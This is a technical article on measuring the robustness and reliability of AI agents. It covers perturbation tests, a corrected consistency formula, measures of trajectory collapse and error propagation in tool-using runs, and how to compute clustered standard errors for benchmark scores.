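| Faults injected | Successful runs out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 |
| Incomplete replies only | 78 |
| Mixed | 77 |
| Rate limits only | 75 |

Gupta names rate limits as the most harmful fault and suggests that mixed faults may partly cancel out. But a mixture that includes milder faults should do less harm than rate limits alone, even without cancellation, and the rows differ by only two runs. The surface is a good way to organise a test, but it needs far more tasks and runs than this test had.

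### Rare, large losses

Every score so far averages over perturbations. Suppose a tester applies 20 styles of rewording to the whole set of tasks, and agent A falls from 80% to an average of 70%. A might score 70% under every style, or 77% under 18 of them and 7% under the other two. The perturbed accuracy, the drop and the ratio are the same in both cases, but in the second, A is nearly useless to any customer who writes in one of those two styles.

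Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, give a definition that counts such losses separately. An agent is (*δ*, *ε*, *β*)-robust if

Pr( *J*(*ξ*) ≥ *J̄* − *ε* ) ≥ 1 − *β*.

Here *ξ* is a perturbation drawn at random from a chosen distribution, *J*(*ξ*) is the agent's expected return under it, and *J̄* is the average of *J*(*ξ*) over that distribution. For a pass-or-fail task, the return can be the success rate. The radius *δ* is the largest perturbation allowed, *ε* is the tolerated loss (not Gupta's rewording strength), and *β* is the largest acceptable probability of exceeding that loss. A stricter version, uniform robustness, requires that no perturbation within the radius cause a loss greater than *ε*.

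With a tolerated loss of 15 points, the threshold for agent A is 70 − 15 = 55%. The steady version never falls below it, so it passes the test. The uneven version falls below it under two of the 20 styles, a probability of 0.10, and fails because this exceeds *β* = 0.05.

A tester who borrows this definition has to change it in two ways. First, the tester has to change the requests instead of the model. Wang, Li and colleagues add noise to the model's internal states, remove parts of the network or store its numbers at lower precision, because they want to train models that withstand such changes. Second, the tester needs another way to measure the size of a change. Edit distance, the obvious candidate for reworded requests, poorly predicts how much harm a rewording does.

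The definition also needs a different baseline. It measures losses from the average perturbed result, so an agent that fell from 80% to 20% under every perturbation would pass with *ε* = 0. Replacing *J̄* with the clean score *C* measures how much of its clean performance an agent keeps. This changes agent A's threshold to 65% but leaves the verdicts the same.

Verifying a small *β* takes many perturbations. Even if the tester knew the exact success rate under each one, supporting *β* = 0.05 at 95% confidence would take 59 randomly drawn perturbations with no excessive loss, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The Princeton protocol uses five paraphrases per task, and five perturbations with no excessive loss would rule out only probabilities of an excessive loss above about 45%. The result also applies only to the distribution the tester drew from, and rewordings from a language model may not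 resemble real customers' messages.

Rabanser and colleagues guard against the same danger for safety but not for robustness. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability (how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and robustness. They leave safety out because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still have a high average.

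### The consistency score that Princeton corrected

The (2*p* − 1)² formula for consistency replaced an earlier one that gave almost no information about tasks with mixed results. For a task with *K* runs and an observed success rate *p*, Princeton originally calculated

consistency = 1 − *s*² / (*p*(1 − *p*)),

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero, and clipped the result to the range from 0 to 1. The numerator *s*² was the sample variance, the sum of squared differences from *p* divided by *K* − 1.

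When every outcome is 0 or 1, the squared differences from the mean add up to *Kp*(1 − *p*), where *K* is the number of runs and *p* is the success rate. The sample variance is therefore *Kp*(1 − *p*)/(*K* − 1). Dividing it by *p*(1 − *p*) leaves *K*/(*K* − 1), which doesn't depend on *p*. Each task with mixed results therefore got 1 − *K*/(*K* − 1), or −1/(*K* − 1). With five runs that is −0.25, whether three or four of them succeeded, and clipping raised it to 0. A task scored 1 only if all five runs had the same result, so the published average was the share of tasks for which this was true.

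Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and Princeton corrected it in June 2026. Princeton attributed the mistake to its use of the sample variance, which is *K*/(*K* − 1) times the variance of the observed runs. That explains the negative numbers but not the whole failure. Using the variance of the observed runs, *p*(1 − *p*), with the old denominator would have made the ratio 1 for every mixed task, and the score would still have been 0.

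The repair also required a different denominator. The corrected formula divides by 0.25, the largest variance that any set of pass-or-fail results can have, instead of the variance at the observed success rate:

1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/0.25 = 1 − 4*p* + 4*p*² = (2*p* − 1)².

The effect of each change is easiest to see with five runs:

| Successes | Old formula, after clipping | New variance only | New denominator only, unclipped | Both changes |
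|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.04 |

The table of formulas in Rabanser and colleagues' final paper uses the new denominator, but a passage in the appendix still describes the old one.

One argument for changing only the denominator is that the sample variance is an unbiased estimate of an agent's true variance. Over many tasks, the scores in the fourth column would therefore average out to the true consistency, provided that nobody clipped the negative ones. The corrected formula is still biased upward when there are few runs. Princeton chose it to describe the runs it observed rather than to estimate what the agent would do if it repeated the tasks indefinitely.

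The correction does not change the robustness ratios, but it does affect the overall reliability score, in which outcome consistency has a weight of one ninth. For an agent that succeeds four times out of five on every task, the correction raises outcome consistency from 0 to 0.36, which raises overall reliability by 0.04.

Even the corrected score isn't enough on its own, because an agent that consistently fails gets a perfect score. In Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent with 32.1% accuracy has a higher outcome consistency (0.69) than one with 80.8% accuracy (0.65).

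### Which scores to report together

The most useful figures to publish are *C* and *P* for each kind of perturbation, along with the number of tasks and the number of runs per task. Readers can then calculate the drop or the ratio themselves and see when a ratio is based on only a few solved tasks. For agents A and B, "80% to 70%" and "40% to 32%" are more informative than the ratios 0.875 and 0.80, and take up little more space.

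Some information can't be recovered from those two rates, so a full result also needs:

- The worst result for any style or type of perturbation, and the share of perturbations that exceeded a loss fixed in advance. These reveal the uneven version of agent A.
- Pass^*k* in both conditions, with the same *k*, and the consistency of the clean runs, since single-run averages show neither.
- The cost of the successful runs. In Xu and colleagues' tests of Hunyuan-3-High, perturbations raised the average number of tokens in a successful run by 73%, while the median barely moved. A few runs had become very expensive, and every score based on success alone counted them as if nothing had gone wrong.

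If a leaderboard has room for only one robustness number, the uncapped ratio is a reasonable choice, shown next to the clean score. The clean score shows how accurate the agent is on unchanged inputs, and multiplying it by the ratio gives the perturbed accuracy.

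## Tracing how a run goes wrong

All failed runs count the same in a success rate. Suppose Yusuf's agent fails the exchange task twice. In the first run, it makes five tidy calls and orders a thermostat that doesn't work with Google Home. In the second, it makes the keyboard-first mistake described earlier, repeats the rejected thermostat call, reopens the order, searches the catalogue again and reaches the limit of 30 actions without finishing. Both runs score 0, even though the agent misjudged a product in the first and couldn't recover from a mistake in the second.

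The second run is a trajectory collapse, in which an early error or disturbance leads to others and the agent never recovers. Researchers have no agreed measure of this, and they use different names for the parts they do measure. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) looks for "meltdown", in which an agent's tool calls become disorderly. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts cases of "irrecoverable drift", in which an agent makes some progress and then no more. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) measures how far an agent strays from the tools that successful runs used. None of these measures alone can show that one error caused the next.

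### Harmless variety and steady error

An unusual run can still be a good one, because several routes can lead to the same correct result. Yusuf's agent can make the same exchange whether it opens his customer profile first or goes straight to the order. Bjarnason and colleagues found that even runs with identical setups often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens.

A run can also fail without any sign of disorder. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. GPT-5 submitted a patch (a proposed code change) in all 250 of its runs, but only 44% of the patches passed the project's tests. On 19 of the 50 tasks, it submitted five patches and all five failed. The same happened with Llama 4 on 33 tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 4.

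One of these tasks concerns Astropy, an astronomy library that silently converts a certain kind of array when a user adds it to a table. The fix is to delete the four lines that do the conversion. Claude read the bug report as a request to keep the conversion and warn users about it. It spent 30 to 50 steps per run on the warning and submitted it every time. GPT-5 made the same mistake in 7 steps. An operator watching for crashes, loops or missing patches would not have noticed the mistake.

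Mehta argues that the agents repeat the same misreading, because their failed patches for the same task are far more alike than patches for different tasks. For GPT-5, the text overlap is 0.27 within a task and 0.01 between tasks. But any two patches for the same bug will probably edit the same file, whether or not they work. Across all 50 tasks, GPT-5's patches for the same bug had an average similarity of 0.29, apparently on the same measure, so its consistently failing patches were no more alike than average. Five failures also don't prove that an agent always fails. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time will fail five runs in a row 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

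Steady error needs a different remedy from collapse, because restarting the run will usually produce another wrong answer. Asking the agent to explain the bug before editing didn't help much in Mehta's tests. GPT-5's success rate rose from 44.4% to 46.0%, and Claude's fell from 65.2% to 64.8%.

Mehta's results also show that whether an agent counts as consistent depends on what the tester compares. An agent can take 50 steps in every run and still write a different patch each time. Across 200 combinations of model and task, variation in the number of steps had almost no correlation with variation in the commands (0.14) and a slightly negative correlation with variation in the patches.

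### The distance between two runs

To compare runs in more detail, a tester can treat each one as a sequence of tool names. Here are three invented runs of the exchange task:

| Run | Tool calls in order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | find customer, open order, view product, view product, exchange | success |
| B | find customer, open order, view product, exchange, view product, exchange | failure |
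| C | find customer, open profile, open order, list catalogue, view product, view product, exchange | success |

Run B makes the keyboard-first mistake. Run C makes two unnecessary calls and does the job correctly.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how often each run uses each tool. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of frequencies and *M* is their average, then

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*),

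where each sum covers all the tools. The result is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the runs have no tool in common. The exchange call makes up a fifth of run A and a third of run B, and the other frequencies differ only slightly, so the divergence is just 0.017. This measure ignores order. If an agent made run A's calls backwards, the divergence would still be 0.

Zhang and Guo applied normalised edit distance to the characters of a text. A tester can also apply it to tool calls, and it takes their order into account. Inserting one exchange call turns run A into run B, and the longer run has six calls, so the distance is 1/6, or 0.17.

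A tester who knows a good path can measure a run's distance from that path instead of from another run. One simple method divides the number of distinct tools that the good path and the agent's run share by the number that appear in at least one of them, then subtracts the result from 1. If run A is the good path, run B has a distance of 0 because it uses the same four tools.

| Measure | A and B (B fails) | A and C (C succeeds) |
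|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.017 | 0.160 |
| Normalised edit distance | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Distance from the good path's tools | 0 | 0.33 |

All three measures place the failed run closer to run A than the successful one is. None of them reflects that an early exchange call locks the order, while an extra look at the catalogue changes nothing. They also leave out the arguments of each call, so a run that called the same tools as run A in the same order but chose the wrong thermostat would have a distance of 0 on every measure.

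These distances are therefore more useful for finding runs worth reading than for judging those runs. A tester can make the distances more informative by including each call's arguments or by giving more weight to calls that the agent can't undo.

### Looking for disorder inside one run

Khanal and colleagues' Meltdown Onset Point needs neither a second run nor a good path. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its calls over different tools. For the last five calls, the entropy is

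*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of those calls that went to each tool. Five calls to one tool give 0 bits, and five calls to five different tools give 2.32. The onset point is the first step at which *H* is above a threshold and has also risen by more than a set amount since five steps earlier. Khanal and colleagues set the threshold at 1.711 bits and the required rise at 0.

The window holds only five calls. Five calls spread over three tools have an entropy of at most 1.52 bits, and five calls spread over four tools have 1.92 bits. The rule therefore flags a meltdown whenever an agent uses at least four different tools in five calls, after five calls with less variety.

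Entropy also often rises when an agent is working normally. Suppose a coding agent reads five files, then lists a folder, reads another file, edits it, runs the tests and reads the result. The entropy of its tool calls rises from 0 to 1.92 bits, so the rule flags a meltdown even though the agent has just begun to fix the bug.

The rule also misses most loops. An agent that keeps calling one tool has an entropy of 0, and one that cycles through three tools can't reach the threshold. Khanal and colleagues' own example of disorganised behaviour (read, write, read, search, read, write) uses only three tools, so the rule wouldn't report it.

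In one of Mehta's tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro used all 250 steps in each of its five runs, repeating the same search and display commands without editing anything. Mehta detected such runs with a much simpler check, which looks for any sequence of three commands that occurs at least three times. The check flagged every task on which Gemini never submitted a patch, and raised no false alarms for Claude or GPT-5.

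Khanal and colleagues have not yet checked their rule against runs that people labelled as meltdowns. They postponed the labelling and left the table for the rule's precision and recall blank, so the share of reported meltdowns that are real is still unknown. The rule's thresholds come from 1,590 runs on short tasks, not from labelled runs.

### What the long-horizon study found

Khanal and colleagues introduced the Meltdown Onset Point in a study for which they wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person, from under five minutes to over two hours. They ran each of ten open models three times per task in each of two harnesses, and completed 23,392 of 23,760 planned runs.

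In the basic harness, the average success rate fell with task length:

| Time a person would need | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1% |

Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit by splitting each task into three to six weighted subtasks. In one task, an agent has to fix a program that sends too many database queries. It earns 0.25 for identifying the cause, 0.35 for reducing the queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. Partial credit distinguishes an agent that nearly finishes from one that never gets started, but it doesn't show why either one failed.

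By this measure, the type of work mattered more than its length. Average credit in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, so an agent has few chances to go wrong.

The second harness let agents write notes to themselves. This didn't help any of the ten models on tasks longer than 30 minutes, although notes might be expected to help an agent that loses track of its work. Four models lost between 0.06 and 0.14 in partial credit, and the others lost 0.03 or less. Khanal and colleagues suggest that writing and rereading the notes used up steps and context that the agents needed for the task.

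The meltdown results are harder to interpret. On the longest tasks, the rule flagged meltdowns in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, but in at most 4% of any other model's. Yet these two models earned the most partial credit on those tasks. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox and attribute it to strong models attempting ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral out of control. A more likely explanation is that the rule detects variety in tool use, and strong models use more tools because they get further into the task. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing whether the flagged runs failed more often than the same model's other runs, but the published meltdown table gives only how often and how early the rule fired.

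Another of the study's measures is the variance of results on long tasks divided by the variance on short ones. The four strongest models had ratios above 2.3, which Khanal and colleagues treat as a sign of capability. But the variance of pass-or-fail results is largest when the success rate is near 50%, so a model whose success rate falls from 94% on short tasks to 83% on long ones will have a high ratio whatever happens inside its runs. The variance formula *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate, alone gives a ratio of 2.4 for MiniMax M2.5, close to the reported 2.6.

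### Whether errors feed on each other

In the simplest model of a long run, each step has the same probability of success, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the run. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time then completes a 50-step run with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61.

Khanal and colleagues argue that real agents do worse than they would if their errors were independent. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks. If long tasks have four times as many steps, it would solve 0.758⁴, or 33%, of them with independent errors, but it solved only 22.2%. They conclude that errors make later errors more likely.

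The other models don't support this conclusion. The same calculation for all ten shows that eight did better on long tasks than independent errors predict. Mistral 24B, for example, solved 62.6% of long tasks, while the formula predicts 30%. The factor of four is a guess, and long tasks differ from short ones in more than length, so we can't tell from falling success rates whether one error makes another more likely.

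An appendix to the study also wrongly claims, in the theory behind its argument, that correlated errors make an error-free run less likely. With a fixed error rate per step, they generally make it more likely, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. In the extreme case where 1% of runs go wrong at every step and the rest never do, the error rate per step is 1%, but 99% of runs are error-free, compared with 61% if errors were independent.

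What matters more is whether an agent can recover. Suppose it goes off course with probability *a* at each step and, once off course, gets back with probability *r* at each step. The chance that it is on course after *n* steps is

*r*/(*a* + *r*) + [*a*/(*a* + *r*)] × (1 − *a* − *r*)ⁿ.

With *a* = 0.01, the chance that the agent is on track after 50 steps is 61% if it never recovers, 74% if *r* = 0.02, and 95% if *r* = 0.2. Two agents that make first mistakes equally often can therefore have very different success rates, and only the one that seldom recovers will show trajectory collapse. To estimate *r*, the chance of recovering at each step, a tester has to examine the steps that follow a mistake within a run.

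### Leaving the usual path

Lee did this with published trajectories from Toolathlon, in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. Lee compared runs within combinations of model and task where some runs succeeded and others failed. Of the 2,286 combinations with three runs, 515 had mixed results, and Lee could analyse 488 of them. Because the model and task are the same within each combination, neither a weak model nor a hard task can explain why one run failed and another succeeded.

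For each task, Lee defined a "canonical path" as the set of tools, ignoring order, that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. Adherence is the overlap between that set and the tools used in a run, calculated in the same way as for Yusuf's runs.

Overlap was 0.060 higher on average in successful runs than in failed ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.043 to 0.077. The gap remained when Lee adjusted for run length, removed the most influential task or counted only tools that weren't specific to one application. Lee estimates that a gap of this size is associated with a 5.3-point difference in the chance of success. But the successful runs had more overlap in only about 60% of the combinations.

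Lee then measured the gap at different points in the run, using 454 of the combinations:

| Share of the run completed | Gap in overlap |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 |
| 25% | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.012 |
| 75% | 0.015 |
| 100% | 0.039 |

The gap is not statistically detectable up to the halfway point. Lee takes this as evidence of gradual drift rather than a single early wrong turn. But the confidence interval at halfway runs from −0.002 to 0.026, so the data are compatible with no gap at that point and also with one larger than the 0.015 gap detected at 75%.

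Lee also looked at 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls to see whether calling a tool outside the canonical set leads to more such calls. After one such call, the chance that the next was also outside the set rose by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1% to about 41%. This is the most direct evidence that deviations come in clusters.

The increase is weaker evidence of collapse. After an off-path call, the next call was more likely to return to the path than to stay off it. If the chance of staying off were a constant 41%, an excursion would last 1.7 calls on average. The increase was also nearly as large in runs that succeeded (20.7 points) as in runs that failed (24.7). Part of it may reflect how agents work, since an agent that opens an unusual application will often make several calls there before it has what it needs.

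### Does leaving the path cause the failure?

Lee's title calls canonical path deviation a "causal mechanism" of failure. Lee argues that comparing runs works like an experiment because they differ only through random sampling. But sampling doesn't vary adherence to the canonical path separately from everything else in the run. An agent that misreads a file may call unusual tools and give a wrong answer as a result, and making it use the usual tools would not correct the misreading. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved difference between runs could cause both low adherence and failure.

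Failure may also lower adherence. In Lee's worked example, an agent has to create a milestone on GitHub, and the canonical set is a tool that fetches data, one that writes a file and one called "claim_done". An agent that gets stuck never reaches the last two, so failing to finish lowers its overlap with the set. The same effect would explain why most of the gap appears in the final quarter of the run.

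In that example, the failed run matches the successful one for five steps, switches to a different fetching tool at the sixth, and makes 32 more off-path calls without writing the file. This looks like a single wrong turn about a sixth of the way through, followed by a collapse, so it doesn't fit gradual drift very well either.

Across the whole sample, however, how early a run first left the path had almost no correlation (−0.02) with whether it succeeded, so many first departures must have been harmless.

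Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence at the 75% point would raise their success rate by 8.8 points, from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee calculated this gain without running a trial, and assumed that a restarted run would follow the path as closely as a successful one. An ordinary restart gives only another random run. Runs in the mixed combinations succeed about 49% of the time, so the gain might be closer to 5 points.

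The study shows that failed runs wander more than successful runs of the same model on the same task, but it does not show whether the wandering makes them fail. An experiment could test this by copying an agent's state partway through a run, letting one copy continue, and steering the other back towards the usual tools. Lee proposes this experiment but has not carried it out.

### How a false tool result spreads

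Liu and colleagues introduced the faults in PlanBench-XL themselves, so they knew where the problems started. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. An agent can't see the full list of tools, so it has to search for the ones it needs and then chain at least five calls to reach the answer. To perturb a task, Liu and colleagues replace some of the necessary tools with faulty ones but leave at least one working route.

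If an agent needs a tool that returns the status of a refund, for example, it may instead get:

- a tool that returns an explicit error, such as "endpoint unavailable";
- a tool that appears to work and returns a false value;
- a tool with a related but different purpose, such as checking the status of the order.

GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the original tasks. It solved about 30% when only one working route was left, and 11.4% when that route was the longest one available. For all four models tested, false values lowered success more than either of the other faults did alone. The third kind of fault rarely misled the agents, because the tool's description showed that it did something else.

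Liu and colleagues then traced what agents did with the faulty results when all three kinds were present. After receiving a false value, agents used it as an input to a later call in 42.2% of cases, with rates of 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. After an explicit error the rate was 0%, although agents sometimes kept looking for the tools that would have come next, as if the call had worked.

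This is the clearest evidence in these studies that one fault can lead to further bad steps, but it comes with two qualifications. First, Liu and colleagues describe the false values as superficially plausible, but their example is a refund status of "tuna", which a careful agent should question. A believable false status would probably spread to later steps more easily. Second, the benchmark appears to reject calls that contain values from faulty tools, since one of its measures counts such rejections. The 42.2% may show how often agents tried to reuse a false value, not how often it contaminated later results. A shop's live system might accept a false order number in the right format.

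Liu and colleagues examine failures on the original tasks and classify a call as useful if it produces something that a valid route to the answer needs. They call a failure irrecoverable drift if the agent makes at least one useful call, then a useless one, and never a useful one again. Irrecoverable drift accounts for 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures and 71.3% of Gemini-3.5-Flash's. Across four models, the agent returned to useful calls in only 3.0% of failures.

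Irrecoverable drift is the closest published measure to trajectory collapse, but it is broader, because an agent that makes one useless call and gives up falls into the same category as one that makes 50. GPT-5.4 ended 77% of its failed runs by declaring that it couldn't find the answer, even though its instructions said every task had a solution. The 3.0% isn't a recovery rate, because it leaves out every run in which the agent recovered and succeeded.

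In 78.0% of cases where an agent in a failed run made a useless call, the trajectory shows that it had already found a tool that would have moved the task forward. Agents tended to choose from their latest search results, but the useful tool had often turned up several searches earlier. When Liu and colleagues prompted further exploration each time an agent tried to stop with a wrong answer, success rose by less than five points for most models.

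### Whether the measures track the damage

A useful distance should grow with the harm done and ignore changes that do none. Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *WorkflowPerturb*, tested this for written workflows, which are plans that list the steps of a job and the order they depend on. They took 4,973 workflows and had language models remove, merge or reword 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps. They then checked how seven similarity scores responded. Three of the scores show the range of results:

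| Score | 10% of steps removed | 30% removed | 50% removed | 50% only reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph match | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| BERTScore | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Language-model judge | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.99 |

The graph match pairs steps with similar meanings and checks that their connections agree. Its score falls steadily as steps disappear, mostly because it counts the steps that remain. A six-step workflow that loses three steps scores 0.67 based on the step count alone. Rewording also lowers the score, although the plan is unchanged, because some reworded steps no longer look similar enough to pair.

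BERTScore, which compares the meaning of texts, rose when the damage increased from 30% to 50%. This happened because Kanda and colleagues compared the workflows step by step from the beginning and stopped at the end of the shorter one, and the first steps tend to stay in place. The judge, GPT-4o, was the best at ignoring harmless rewording, but it barely distinguished 30% damage from 50%.

Averages also hide many errors in individual cases. Kanda and colleagues suggest sending a workflow for review when its graph match falls below 0.75. This threshold misses 41.6% of workflows that have lost 30% of their steps, and flags 21.5% of workflows that have had half their steps harmlessly reworded. A higher threshold would catch more damaged workflows but raise more false alarms.

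Even a score that passed this test might not reflect harm, because Kanda and colleagues define severity as the share of steps changed. Removing a redundant catalogue search from Yusuf's exchange counts the same as removing the customer's confirmation. The researchers never ran the workflows, so they can't say which changes would have made a job fail. They also didn't test edit distance, canonical-path adherence or the Meltdown Onset Point on actual runs. Doing so would require inserting errors of known severity at chosen steps, letting the agent continue, and checking whether the measure predicts which runs fail.

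## Putting a standard error on the score

The standard error of a robustness score depends on which parts of the study would change if a tester repeated it:

| What can vary | How a tester could repeat it |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Draw new tasks of the same kind |
| Runs | Run the agent again on the same tasks |
| Perturbations | Write new rewordings, or inject faults at other steps |
| Grader | Grade the same trajectories with a second judge |
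| Serving conditions | Run the model on another day, on other hardware or through another provider |

An error bar covers only the variation that the tester repeated or resampled. If every run uses the same five rewordings, for example, extra runs can't show how much the score depends on those five.

### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary when the same evaluation is repeated. They tested three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which produced 60,000 trajectories. Across the combinations, the gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation from 0.7 to 1.8 points. A developer who evaluates each model once could therefore report a gain of 2 or 3 points when nothing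 has improved.

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the standard deviation, which rose in four of the six combinations of model and harness and stayed the same in the other two. Ten runs are too few to show that temperature 0 makes scores less stable, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter of its value. Lowering the temperature also changed what the test was measuring, since DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness and from 34.4% to 19.2% in the other.

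In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this can turn variation between runs into variation between tasks, which repeating the runs can't average out. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Temperature 0 rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

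Runs of the same agent diverge only a little later at temperature 0 than at its usual temperature. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, the median pair of runs first differed at the 56th token instead of the 5th. Many such differences are harmless, but Bjarnason and colleagues give an example that ended in opposite results. Two runs of Qwen3-32B on a bug in Django, a web framework, were identical for 93 tokens. Then one searched a whole directory and succeeded, while the other searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. Bjarnason and colleagues trace the failure to the 94th token, but the failed run had found the right file, so its decisive mistake may have come later.

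### Runs, tasks and benchmarks

The interval around a score can be several times wider depending on whether it is computed over runs or over tasks. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% over ten complete evaluations in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The standard error over runs is 1.1/√10, or 0.35 points.

To find out how well the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind, a tester has to include the variation between tasks. Miller treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger population and splits the variance of the score into two parts:

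variance = [Var(*x*) + E(*σ*²)/*K*] / *n*,

where *n* is the number of tasks, *K* the number of runs per task, *x* a task's true success rate, and *σ*² the variance of a single run's result on a task. With one run per task, the two parts add up to 0.635 × 0.365/500, which gives a standard error of 2.15 points. Variation between runs contributes 1.1 points, so the choice of tasks contributes √(2.15² − 1.1²), or 1.85. Averaging ten runs shrinks only the first part.

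| Question about Devstral-2 | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How would it do on the same 500 tasks again? | 0.35 points | 62.8% to 64.2% |
| How would it do on 500 other tasks of this kind? | 1.88 points | 59.8% to 67.2% |

A deployer needs the second interval, because tomorrow's requests won't be the benchmark's tasks.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, resampled whole benchmarks to estimate the uncertainty in their results. They tested models on question-answering rather than agents on long tasks, and measured how far accuracy fell when they added typos, stray spaces and similar noise to the questions. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.49 points under the worst of six word-level edits, with a 95% interval from 4.22 to 10.12. They calculated the interval by drawing six benchmarks with replacement from the six they had used, recalculating the drop, and repeating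 this 10,000 times.

The result indicates how much the drop depends on the choice of benchmark. But six benchmarks can form only 462 different combinations, so the 10,000 repetitions add very little information. At least one of the intervals also can't describe the same quantity as the estimate beside it, because the reported drop for Llama-3.1-70B under paraphrasing is −0.01 and its interval is 0.00 to 0.98.

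Resampling the wrong thing can make a weak result look very strong. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built a controller that decides when an agent should act, search or ask the user. On 89 families of tasks not used in training, the controller raised the score of an agent based on Qwen3-4B by 0.0575, with a standard error of 0.0095, which put the gain six standard errors above zero. However, the standard error came from 22 splits of the same pool of families, and more splits would have reduced it further without adding any tasks. When the researchers calculated an interval over families instead, it included zero.

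### Why five runs don't count as five tasks

A robustness test usually includes several runs of each task, and these runs tend to have the same result because some tasks are easy for the agent and others are hard. Suppose an agent attempts 26 tasks five times each and succeeds in 80% of the 130 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2/130) = 0.035.

To account for the grouping, the tester first averages the five runs on each task. If the 26 averages have a standard deviation of 0.35, the standard error is

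0.35/√26 = 0.069,

almost twice as large. Statisticians call this a clustered standard error, with each task as a cluster. Miller gives a formula that also works when some tasks have more runs than others:

SE = (1/*N*) √[ Σ_tasks ( Σ_runs (*s* − *s̄*) )² ],

where *N* is the total number of runs, *s* is the result of a run and *s̄* is the overall average. The formula adds up the deviations within each task before squaring them. If all five runs fail, their deviations reinforce each other, and if the results are mixed, they partly cancel. Here the formula gives 0.067, a little less than 0.069, because it divides by 26 where the ordinary standard deviation divides by 25.

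The design effect, a measure from survey research, shows how much information the grouping costs:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the share of the variance that lies between tasks. In the example *ρ* is about 0.71, so the design effect is 3.8, and the 130 runs are worth about 34 independent ones. Extra runs would add little. Even an unlimited number of runs on the same 26 tasks would only reduce the standard error from 0.069 to 0.066, while doubling the number of tasks would reduce it to 0.049.

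The naive standard error in the example, 0.035, is 49% too small, and underestimates of this size are common in practice. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Messing that found typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

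When several tasks share a perturbation, their runs can form a cluster larger than a single task. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) renamed tools and tested each renamed tool on five tasks, three times per task. A new name that confuses the agent affects all 15 runs, so the researchers treated each tool as one cluster. The tester should group runs at the level where the change was made, which may also be a reworded template or a damaged policy document that several tasks share.

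### When the tasks come from a few sources

Tasks can also resemble each other because they come from the same source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect in two benchmarks. One of them, GSM-Symbolic, is built from templates of school arithmetic problems, each with many variants that use different names and numbers. When Qiu drew one problem from each of 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. When the 100 problems were instead ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points.

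In SWE-bench Verified, tasks from the same software repository are much less alike than questions from the same template in GSM-Symbolic. Repositories typically account for about 3.4% of the variance in results, while templates account for about three quarters. But the 500 tasks come from only 12 repositories, an average of about 42 each, and even a small *ρ* matters when clusters are this large. If the score is meant to generalize to other repositories, the design effect is about 1 + 41 × 0.034, or 2.4. That would make the interval over tasks for Devstral-2 about 1.5 times as wide, and the true increase is probably larger because the repositories differ greatly in size.

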